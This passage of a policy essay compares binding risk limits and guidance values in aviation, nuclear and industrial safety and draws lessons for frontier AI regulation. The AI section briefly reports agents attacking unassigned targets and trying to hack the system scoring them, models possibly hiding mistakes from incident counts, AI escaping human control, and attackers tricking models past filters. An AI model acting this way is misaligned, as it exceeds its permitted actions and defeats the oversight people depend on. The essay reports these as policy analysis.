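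Equipment caused very little of the excess in the Pacific, where technical risk was 0.22 in a billion, less than a tenth of its allowance. Most of the rest came from human error, especially when one control centre handed an aircraft over to the next and the two had different information about its height. Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, warned airlines and controllers about such errors in *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025).

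The risk from these handover errors depends heavily on how long they last. Asia reported 458 in 2025 and the Pacific 70, but the average error lasted about 11 seconds in Asia and more than two minutes in the Pacific, where controllers have less surveillance. Between Incheon and Shanghai, the receiving controllers caught all 86 reported errors before the aircraft entered their airspace, so these added nothing to the estimated risk.

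Two long events accounted for 44 percent of the 2025 estimate of vertical risk in the North Atlantic. Without them, the estimate would still have been 12.4 in a billion, about two and a half times the target.

### What planners did about it

Controllers over the North Atlantic now ask crews to confirm their assigned route and report the next two points on it. These checks address the mistake of preparing to fly the original flight plan after controllers have changed the route. Such cases made up 39 percent of reported events in 2025, and controllers prevented the deviation in nine out of ten of them. Aircraft also broadcast their positions, which helps controllers end deviations sooner.

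Between Hawaii and the North American mainland, the vertical risk fell from 15.1 in a billion in 2024 to 6.4 in 2025. The number of reported errors hardly changed, but their total duration halved. Controllers there have a tool that warns them of conflicts caused by incorrect handover information, but they have to start it manually. Honolulu's control centre expects to have a new computer system fully in use in 2027.

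The control centres at Manila and Ujung Pandang, in Indonesia, have exchanged flight data automatically since 2020. Even so, the boundary between them was still on the region's list of hot spots in 2025, and its estimated risk had doubled in a year.

### An exceeded target in open airspace

For a region as a whole, the target level of safety now serves as a guidance value, not a legal limit, and planners must look for causes and remedies when risk exceeds it. North Atlantic traffic reached a record 2.39 million flight hours in 2025, even though vertical risk exceeded the target for the fourth consecutive year. The target worked more like a limit before vertical separation was reduced to 1,000 feet, when the panel used it to decide whether the reduction was technically feasible.

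There are good reasons not to restore the 2,000-foot separation automatically. ICAO points out in its manual that putting flight levels closer together does not make human errors more frequent. If a controller sends an aircraft to an occupied level, it is in danger under either separation, and the old rule would put the same traffic on about half as many levels.

A strict penalty could also discourage reporting. The estimates depend on pilots and controllers admitting mistakes, and if a bad year closed the airspace, everyone who used it would have a reason not to report them. The estimates are already limited by what gets reported. For example, North Korea's airspace had an estimated vertical risk of zero in 2025, based on 319 flight hours and no reported deviations.

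However, planners could take other measures, such as restricting traffic where handover errors last longest. The lack of any deadline is harder to defend than the decision to keep the airspace open. ICAO's *NAT SPG/62 Advances North Atlantic Air Navigation Modernization and Safety Initiatives* (2026) describes a planning meeting of states, air traffic service providers and industry representatives, all of whom would bear some of the cost of restricting flights. The risk estimates are not fully independent either. *Quantifying Airspace Risk* (Barry, 2024) reports that the mathematician who leads the mathematics subgroup of ICAO's current separation panel works for Airservices Australia. That company provides air traffic control, and his team there also runs a regional monitoring agency. The agency did report that the risk in its own area had more than doubled in 2025, though still within the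 target.

ICAO maintains that the North Atlantic "meets or exceeds global expectations" for safety even in years when it misses the target. In April 2026 the oversight group's chair called the region "operationally sound today" in ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026). The region recorded no accidents from 2022 to 2025, but this is weak evidence of safety because, even if the estimates of vertical collision risk were exactly right, only about 0.09 collisions would be expected in those four years.

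The same briefing included plans to evaluate whether the target was realistic. Mathematicians are also revising the collision risk model for the 2026 estimates, partly to reduce the influence of unusually long deviations. They may be right that a few events distort the yearly figure, and better surveillance is a good reason to update the model. But long deviations are the most dangerous, and the revision comes after four years above the target. Unless the planners also publish a 2026 figure from the old model, outsiders will not be able to tell how much of any fall in the estimated risk comes from safer flying.

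## Binding limits and guidance values compared

North Atlantic airspace has stayed open although its collision risk has been above target for four years, but a Dutch council cannot approve a house where the risk from a factory is even slightly over the limit. The table compares the legal force of the main values.

| Regime | Who proposed it | Who adopted it | Value | Legal force | What happens above it |
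|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear stations | HSE; the inspector Barnes for new stations | HSE | 1 in 10,000 a year for the public; benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new stations | Policy, applied through licences | Above 1 in 10,000, the operator reduces the risk or stops |
| American reactors | Advisory committee and NRC staff | NRC commissioners | Early death 5 in 10 million a year, cancer 2 in a million, both averages | Policy goal | Nothing directly, though NRC staff can justify new requirements more easily |
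| Dutch industrial sites, individual risk | Ministries | Ministers, after debate in parliament | 1 in a million a year | Binding since 2004 | No new homes; existing homes must go unless the risk falls |
| Dutch industrial sites, group risk | Ministries | Ministers, after debate in parliament | 1 / (1,000 × N²) a year | Guidance value | The local authority must justify its decision |
| Schiphol, homes | Ministers | Ministers, by decree | 1 in a million a year for new homes, 1 in 100,000 for existing ones | Binding | No new homes; the government buys existing ones when residents leave |
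| Schiphol, traffic | Ministers, from an industry forecast | Ministers, by decree | Risk weight of 9.724 tonnes a year | Binding | An inspector must intervene |
| British homes near hazardous sites | HSE | HSE | 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million a year for a dangerous dose | Advice | The council may still approve; a minister may take over |
| British offshore workers | Operators, following HSE's general limit | Operators, if HSE accepts the safety case | 1 in 1,000 a year | Criterion in the safety case | HSE can reject the case, and the platform cannot operate |
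| British offshore refuges | HSE | HSE, in guidance | Loss of the refuge below 1 in 1,000 a year | Guidance value | HSE can reject the case |
| Aircraft systems | British aviation authority | FAA, in a circular | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | Guidance on a binding rule | The manufacturer redesigns, or shows compliance another way |
| Airspace | North Atlantic planning group | ICAO's regions, by agreement | 5 in a billion per flight hour for vertical collisions | Guidance value | Planners look for causes and remedies |

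A figure's legal force alone is a poor guide to what happens when a company fails to meet it. HSE's limit for nuclear stations and the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure are not in binding rules, yet a company that ignored them would be unlikely to get a licence or a certificate. The NRC's commissioners formally adopted the health objectives, but a reactor that misses them can lawfully keep running.

### Twenty homes at 5 in a million

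Suppose a developer wants to build 20 homes at low density near a hazardous plant. The homes would house 44 people, each with a calculated individual risk of 5 in a million a year.

A Dutch council would have to refuse permission for the homes. *Living with Legacy Risk* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2021) explains that the law forbids the homes rather than the risk itself, so the plant may expose an empty field to a risk of 5 in a million. A new plant also cannot get permission if it would push the risk at existing homes above the limit.

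Under HSE's general framework, 5 in a million is tolerable if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Lowering it to the Dutch limit for 50 years would prevent

44 × 4/1,000,000 × 50 = 0.0088 deaths

At £1.8 million per death prevented, that reduction is worth about £16,000. With a tenfold allowance for gross disproportion, the operator would not have to spend more than about £160,000. In the Netherlands, the homes could be built only if somebody achieved the same reduction, whatever it cost.

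The council, advised by HSE, decides whether the British developer gets planning permission, not this framework. HSE's planning zones show the chance of a dangerous dose rather than the chance of death, so an analyst has to know how deadly the possible accidents are to place the homes in a zone. If 80 percent of people who received a dangerous dose or worse at this spot would die, a 5 in a million risk of death means the chance of such a dose is 5 ÷ 0.8, or about 6 in a million. That puts the homes in the middle zone, where HSE does not advise against a small scheme. If only 25 percent would die, the chance is 20 in a million, the homes are in the inner zone, and HSE advises against them. The advice changes at 50 percent, so two sites with the same risk of death can get opposite advice.

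The American objectives apply only to nuclear plants. If the hazard were a reactor, 5 in a million would be ten times the objective for early deaths. However, the objective is an average for everyone within a mile. If another 956 people lived there at a risk of 0.2 in a million, the average would be

(44 × 5 + 956 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.41 in a million

and the reactor would meet the objective of 0.5 in a million. Even if it did not, the NRC's goals would not stop anyone from building the homes.

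A risk figure near 1 in a million can have quite different effects. In the Netherlands, it is the highest risk that a factory may impose on a neighbour. In Britain, HSE stops asking for improvements at roughly this level. HSE also uses the figure on its planning maps to mark the outer edge of a zone where it does not object to small housing schemes.

*Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection* (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003) reports that analysts rarely trust calculated risks like this one to better than a factor of ten in either direction. The true risk at the 20 homes could therefore be from 0.5 to 50 in a million. That whole range is below HSE's upper limit, but it includes the Dutch limit, so a Dutch refusal could result from an error in the compulsory model.

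### Ale's comparison of Britain and the Netherlands

Ben Ale, who helped to make the Dutch policy, compared the two countries' rules for major accident hazards in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005). He concluded that criteria with the same numerical value do not necessarily mean the same thing, because the legal and historical settings differ so much. He was surprised to find that the resulting land use and levels of risk were nevertheless "very similar".

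British and Dutch law differ first in what a company has to prove. In British law, the duty to do what is reasonably practicable relies heavily on a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the judge said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Ale and colleagues see this as typical of a common-law country, where judges settle what the law requires one case at a time. Dutch law allows whatever it does not forbid. With a published limit, a company and its neighbours know in advance what the authorities will permit.

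The British duty is stricter than this contrast may suggest. In a prosecution, the employer has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable. Rimington and colleagues report that the courts upheld this reversed burden of proof after a human-rights challenge. The regulator does not have to wait for an accident. According to ONR, the duty applies wherever harm is a foreseeable possibility, and a company cannot plead that it is unable to afford a measure. Nuclear stations and oil platforms also need approval before they operate. Judges ultimately decide what the duty means, but in these industries inspectors apply it long before a case reaches court.

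Critics of fixed limits say that companies let risk drift up to whatever the law allows. Ale and colleagues reply with the example of speed limits. Some people drive at the maximum when they should slow down, but the limit still reduces serious accidents overall. They add that risk can also drift upwards under a duty without a firm limit, until "as low as reasonably achievable" comes to mean "as large as regulators allow".

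British companies sometimes treat the limit as a stopping point too. Rimington and colleagues describe employers who argue that they have had 100 workers and no fatal accident for 20 years, so their risk must be well below 1 in 1,000 a year and they need not improve. The argument ignores the ALARP duty, and its statistics are weak. Even if the risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no deaths in 2,000 worker-years would be

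0.999^2,000 = 0.135

or about one in seven.

The duty continues below the limit, but it is less clear whether it should always require risk to fall. Jongejan notes that people often interpret ALARA, the related duty, as a continuous effort to reduce risk, but he argues that letting risk rise can sometimes be reasonable. For example, if a safety system became far more expensive to maintain, the money might save more lives elsewhere.

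HSE's upper limit for the public is 100 times the Dutch one, but HSE never expected many people to live close to it. Ale and colleagues write that when the British set exposure limits for chemicals, they tend to prefer a higher limit and rely on strict but flexible regulation to keep exposure below it. The Dutch rely more on the limit itself. This difference may explain why Ale found similar results in the two countries, but companies in both also use much the same technology, which could have produced similar risks under either system.

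Rimington, a former head of HSE, and his co-authors warned the Dutch labour ministry against relying too much on numbers. They thought the Dutch tended to treat a calculated risk as an objective fact, while the British treated it as the product of a particular model. They unsurprisingly preferred the British system, which Rimington had run, but they also listed the conditions it needs, including technically competent inspectors, laws that allow them discretion, and companies willing to cooperate. A country without these would be safer with a fixed limit that an ordinary official can check.

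### Germany, France and Sweden

Many European regulators do not use a numerical limit like the Dutch one. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes a German approach based on qualitative analysis and required distances. A German planner would check the distance between the plant and the 20 homes, and might never consider the figure of 5 in a million. France uses a hybrid method that is close to a full risk calculation but keeps some qualitative elements. Flanders, like the Netherlands, has numerical criteria for individual and societal risk, and applies them to existing as well as new situations.

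Frederic Bouder of Maastricht University found similar differences when he interviewed 32 people about risk policy in France, Germany, Britain and Sweden. He reported to the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment that French officials were reluctant to rely on quantified risk, which was essential to British regulation. Germany preferred fixed standards, and Sweden set goals. These differences had persisted through years of common European rules. Hartford (2009), in *Legal framework considerations in the development of risk acceptance criteria*, argues that risk criteria are mainly political constructs, shaped by the legal system of the place that bears the risk. If so, a country that adopts another's numerical criterion will apply it differently unless it has similar courts and inspectors.

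### How binding limits soften

The Dutch government has applied different risk limits to different hazards. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for floods and 1 in 1,000,000 a year for factories, so homes with a risk between the two limits would be legal behind a dike but illegal beside a factory. Ale and colleagues attribute the tenfold difference to the available budgets.

Flood risk originally helped justify the stricter number. According to *Risk is of all Time* (Ale, 2005), the sea was expected to reach the top of the dikes once in 10,000 years, a dike was ten times less likely to collapse, and drowning was ten times less likely again, which gives 1 in a million a year. Later work found that water would overtop the dikes much more often than officials had assumed. In 2013 the government set the looser flood limit and acknowledged that it was higher than the limit for industry. It argued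 that floods have natural causes and that further protection would cost too much. Flood defences then cost about 0.15 percent of national income a year, compared with the 0.5 percent that the flood commission of the 1950s had considered reasonable.

The argument about natural causes does not work for the earthquakes in the northern province of Groningen, because gas extraction caused them and the state was a partner in the extraction. The affected area has about 200,000 houses. The earthquakes began in 1986, but the government took about 30 years to decide what to do. Reaching 1 in a million would have required demolishing and rebuilding houses, which the government considered too intrusive and expensive. It used the flood limit instead and reinforced the houses.

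At Schiphol, ministers had likewise set a looser threshold for existing homes, and they later raised the ceiling on homes by recalculating it. Bouder found an example outside industrial safety. Sweden negotiated an exemption from European rules on contaminated fish to keep selling Baltic herring, which saved about 400 fishing jobs.

Binding limits do get relaxed, mostly when complying would mean removing something that already exists. The limit for new homes near Dutch factories has remained in place since 2004, perhaps because refusing permission for a house costs much less than demolishing one.

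Calculations are also changed under guidance values. Some offshore operators adjusted their refuge figures, and North Atlantic planners are revising their collision model after missing a guidance value. But a government that cannot meet a binding limit must at least act, for example by issuing a new decree or writing to parliament, and opponents can attack what it does. A risk that exceeds a guidance value can stay too high without any such step.

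### When guidance becomes a limit

In Britain, the limit of 20 mSv a year for radiation workers was guidance before it became law. Rimington and colleagues report that when European states reviewed the legal limit of 50 mSv a year in 1987, most thought a lower one impracticable. Britain had already reduced doses well below 50 mSv, and it adopted 20 mSv in its own practice without having to wait for the other states to agree.

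Guidance can also have the effect of a limit without any change in the law. After Piper Alpha, North Sea oil companies still believed that their platforms were good enough until HSE made them calculate the risks. They then accepted that the risk to workers on some older platforms far exceeded the tolerable level, and HSE could insist on expensive measures such as separate accommodation units. Companies could still argue their own case, but HSE had to accept or reject each case, so it increasingly had to explain what would satisfy it.

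Aircraft manufacturers followed the FAA's draft circular, and British nuclear operators treat ONR's objectives as targets. Fingleton wrote to the prime minister that risk aversion, in a system that punishes failure, was one cause of high costs and delays in the nuclear industry. An operator gains little by testing how far it may depart from guidance if the inspector who wrote the guidance also decides whether the plant may run.

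Other guidance values have remained non-binding. British councils can reject HSE's planning advice, and Dutch transport routes have exceeded the group-risk value in dozens of places. In these cases, the body that decides does not need approval from the body that set the value. The North Atlantic planners can keep their airspace open when risk exceeds the target for much the same reason.

Guidance values seem to become binding in practice when a regulator both controls permission and uses the value in deciding whether to give it. The power to approve plants is not enough on its own. The NRC licenses every reactor, but it has used the American safety goals mainly to restrain its own staff. The evidence for this pattern comes from fewer than a dozen regimes, which differ in many other ways.

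### Legal force and deaths

No outcome study separates the effect of a limit's legal force from other causes. Rimington and colleagues put the British rate of deaths at work at 1.4 per 100,000 employees a year, at most half the rate in France, Spain, Italy or Germany, and credit the ALARP system. But the Netherlands did about as well as Britain in their figures, so the explanation is open to doubt. An article published by ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, argues that the British "reasonably practicable" clause denies workers some of the benefits of European safety law.

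These figures cannot show whether binding limits work better than guidance. The Dutch limit protects neighbours rather than workers. The average British worker's risk was about one-seventieth of HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000, so that limit can have had little direct effect on the national rate. Differences in the mix of industries could matter more than either limit.

Deaths among people living near plants would be a better test, but they are too rare. Ale estimates that a Dutch person who does not work at a chemical plant has a 6 in a billion chance each year of dying in an accident at one. In a population of 16 million, that is about one death every ten years. The Enschede explosion alone killed as many people as would die in about 240 years at that rate, so a comparison of two countries over a few decades would depend mostly on which had recently had a disaster.

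## Which features could carry over to AI

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, and they rarely state it as a probability. The risks include terrorists using a model to acquire a biological weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Only a few companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models, so much of the risk depends on a small number of decisions about what to train and release.

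### Who sets the level now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that, under the commitment, companies could define a threshold by estimated risk or by what a model can do.

Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, chose capability thresholds. For example, a company might require extra safeguards for any model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. A comparable rule for chemical plants would limit the chlorine in a tank without estimating how often tanks burst.

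*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework, apparently OpenAI's, a score of zero for how the company set its risk tolerance. The assessors found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable, or had compared its choice with norms in other industries.

In the European Union, companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to writing down criteria for acceptable risk and going ahead with a model only if it meets them. Each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company must fix this level in advance, so it cannot raise its tolerance just before a release. North Sea oil companies could also choose their own levels, but HSE had already published a maximum risk for workers. The EU has no such maximum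 for AI.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident. It does not set a maximum acceptable yearly chance of such an incident.

The US government's position is unclear. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration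 was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what level of risk would lead officials to step in.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on a factor of two. The concern is that safety work may fall behind if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two "plausible". METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2 percent, so "not yet" depended on a difference much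 smaller than the uncertainty.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 5 November 2026). METR had also criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

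Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The public cannot check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

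The episode is some evidence that outside review works, because METR saw the private figures and could publish its disagreement. Anthropic might have changed its position anyway, though. METR also took part only in applying the threshold, while Anthropic chose the factor of two, measured its own progress, decided when the threshold applied and controlled how much of the evidence the public could read.

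### Where AI differs from the older industries

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable risk estimates the main obstacle to numerical limits. Rasmussen's team had no record of reactor disasters either, but it had some data on how often valves and pumps fail. AI researchers have no comparable list of parts and don't understand well why their systems fail. The nearest precedent is aircraft software, for which the FAA accepts a rigorous development process instead of a probability.

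One partial solution is to split a disaster into steps and ask separate assessors about each. For a biological attack, the steps might be planning it, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it as a weapon and releasing it. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of success, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But if every assessor's figure is too low by a factor of two, the true chance is

2^5 = 32 times as high

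An attacker skilled enough to complete one step is more likely to complete the next, so multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps can understate the risk even if each probability is right.

Deliberate misuse makes these features harder to carry over to AI. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. If a company's filters block 99 of 100 known ways to trick a model, they protect much less once attackers tell each other about the one that still works.

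For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually measure the increase that a model causes. The size of that increase depends on what a company assumes about its competitors. Suppose terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of carrying out a serious attack without AI, and 2 in 1,000 with help from either of two equally capable models. The first company to release its model raises the chance by 1 in 1,000. The second adds almost nothing, because the terrorists can already use the first model. Each company can therefore argue that its own release adds almost no risk if it expects the other to release first.

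The possible harm is also far outside the range regulators considered when they drew their FN lines. The table extends two of the lines from earlier sections. One is the Dutch guidance value for industrial sites. The other starts from the British advisory committee's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths in a local community, and is extended on the assumption that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare.

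| Deaths (at least) | Dutch line, α = 2, per year | British limit extended with α = 1, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion | 1 in 80 billion |

The two lines differ by a factor of 100,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 100 million at a million deaths. The choice of α would therefore matter more than almost any evidence about AI, yet no regulator made that choice with human extinction in mind. Neither line gives weight to future generations, and after extinction nobody would be left to revise the tolerable level.

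Experts' estimates are far above both limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, which asked them to assume that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for every risk, and above 10 percent for five. Even spread over a century, 5 percent is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths, that is five times the looser limit in the table. These are opinions, and expert estimates of reactor failures once varied enormously, but the estimates for AI would have to be far too high for it to meet the limits.

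AI also changes faster than a regulator can hold a consultation. The NRC took almost six years to go from its advisory committee's proposal to the final safety goals. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. A test of one particular ability may therefore soon be out of date, which is an argument for stating the limit as a risk, such as a tolerable chance of a million deaths, that need not change as AI improves.

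Finally, a model released in one country can cause harm in any other. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
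- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these contains a number, but the NRC also began with qualitative goals. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. If an expert body proposes the standards and states adopt them, the process will resemble ICAO's.

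ICAO's members shared an interest in fitting more flights into the same airspace, whereas the leading AI powers are competing. The compact needs the United States and China on board, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain plans to seek this compact before introducing its own AI law. If the talks take years, British developers may have no statutory limit in the meantime.

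### Who chooses and who is heard

Setting a tolerable risk level independently of the company requires a public body with legal authority and enough experts to check the company's work. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave governments, regulators and standards bodies, along with developers, primary responsibility for nearly all the risks. The study concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

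The case against letting offshore operators set their own risk criteria applies even more strongly to AI. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its value or a thousand times.

In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility and not Congress's, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off policy, told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Saunders also mentions a bill to change antitrust law, which the AI companies had asked for.

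A better objection is that neither developers nor governments can estimate the risk alone, because developers know what their models can do and governments have intelligence about who might misuse them. This supports the division of labour described by Koessler and colleagues, in which the regulator sets the tolerable risk and each company works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. The regulator then has to check the company's reasoning, and may need to make its own estimate.

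Amodei moved part of the way towards this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. The government could block a model, even one for internal use, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he expects decisions about what is unacceptable to be contested, given the state of risk assessment.

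Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks had already attacked an earlier bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill covers any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and Sacks feared it would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. Computing power is a poor measure of risk, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models need closer attention. Raising the threshold over time would meet much of Sacks's objection. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any federal law also has to survive a presidential veto, which he sees as a chance for light regulation.

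Publishing reasons and inviting comment would be easier. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A consultation would give outsiders a way to ask for what is missing.

Companies can reasonably keep some evidence secret, such as the details of how to misuse a model, but that does not justify keeping the tolerable level secret. A sentence like "we accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of this" helps neither terrorists nor competitors. The more serious weakness of public consultation is that few people may reply. HSE received 24 comments on nuclear risk, and companies with a direct interest in AI would probably send most of the comments on a proposed limit. A regulator could partly compensate by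 also asking a random sample of the public.

### A limit, a lower target and a trial

Many industries combine a maximum risk with a duty to reduce risk further where practicable. For AI, applying the maximum would require a risk estimate good enough to show that a model exceeded it. Applying the duty would also require a way to compare the cost of a safeguard with its benefit.

Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent

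1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

At £1.8 million per death, a safeguard expected to prevent ten deaths a year is worth £18 million a year, or £180 million with a tenfold allowance for gross disproportion. If the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the most the company should have to spend each year could be anywhere from £18 million to £1.8 billion, so the calculation would settle few arguments. HSE could still usefully ask operators what more they could do, because they can answer without estimating a probability.

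A fixed maximum also leaves out benefits, as the Dutch Health Council committee complained in the case of industrial sites. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delay would also lead to deaths. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to measure benefits when comparing them with risks, but Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue may not reflect something like a fundamental scientific advance. But the people who would die in an AI disaster may have gained little from AI, and a maximum protects them however much everyone else has gained.

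A trial period would let regulators test a limit before it could block anything. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, but for now want the results to inform decisions, not determine them. The NRC's goals could hardly have failed their two-year trial. An AI regulator could instead publish in advance what result would count as failure, then apply the limit to several past releases with known consequences.

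A two-year trial is long at the present speed of AI development. Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that slowing down cannot wait for a mature science of risk assessment. Companies have also had a kind of trial since the Seoul summit, setting their own thresholds and facing no legal penalty. A trial of perhaps six months would be easier to defend, especially if companies had to follow some basic precautions during it.

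### Grading and measurement by outsiders

Boeing employees graded the hazard of MCAS, and other Boeing employees accepted the analysis on the FAA's behalf. To avoid the same arrangement, an AI regulator would need people outside the company to decide how dangerous a model's capabilities are. They would have to examine the model itself, and again after any important change. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful after its first assessment, and an AI company can likewise give a model new tools or let it work longer without supervision.

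The terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for the reviews it published in November, and Anthropic could redact non-public information. Amodei's proposal would require every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and government agencies or organisations they license would test the models.

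Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that independent reviewers would stop a dangerous model. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue, and companies might go on as before "with a stamp of approval". Regulators might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The AI Security Institute's assessment gives his doubts some support. The Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

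These are good reasons to distrust a certificate of safety, but not to let the company grade itself, since its employees would use the same weak methods and have more reason to be optimistic. If reviewers cannot tell whether a capability is dangerous, the rules could require them to choose the more serious grade.

To measure risk regularly against a published target, a regulator would need to count events that happen often enough. Aircraft collisions are too rare, so airspace monitors count height errors and handover mistakes. An AI regulator could count near misses, such as an agent attacking a computer that nobody had told it to attack. Ball describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was scoring them. Incident-reporting laws could supply the data if every company had to use the same definitions.

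The count of reported incidents could still mislead, because it would also fall if a model hid its mistakes or a company monitored its models less. A regulator could exempt companies from punishment for incidents they report promptly and punish them for those they conceal. Whenever it changes how it counts incidents, it should also publish results from both the old and new methods for a while.

### What happens above the limit

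A limit needs a consequence that everyone knows beforehand. Koessler and colleagues list several options short of a ban. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to tell its board or the regulator, run further tests, or get permission to continue. The mildest options leave the company free to proceed, just as North Atlantic airspace stays open when its risk exceeds the target.

Amodei prefers a consequence with a fixed length. Under his outline, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If the company kept to it throughout,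 Lifland estimates that it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. His figures come from a forecasting model and have wide uncertainty ranges.

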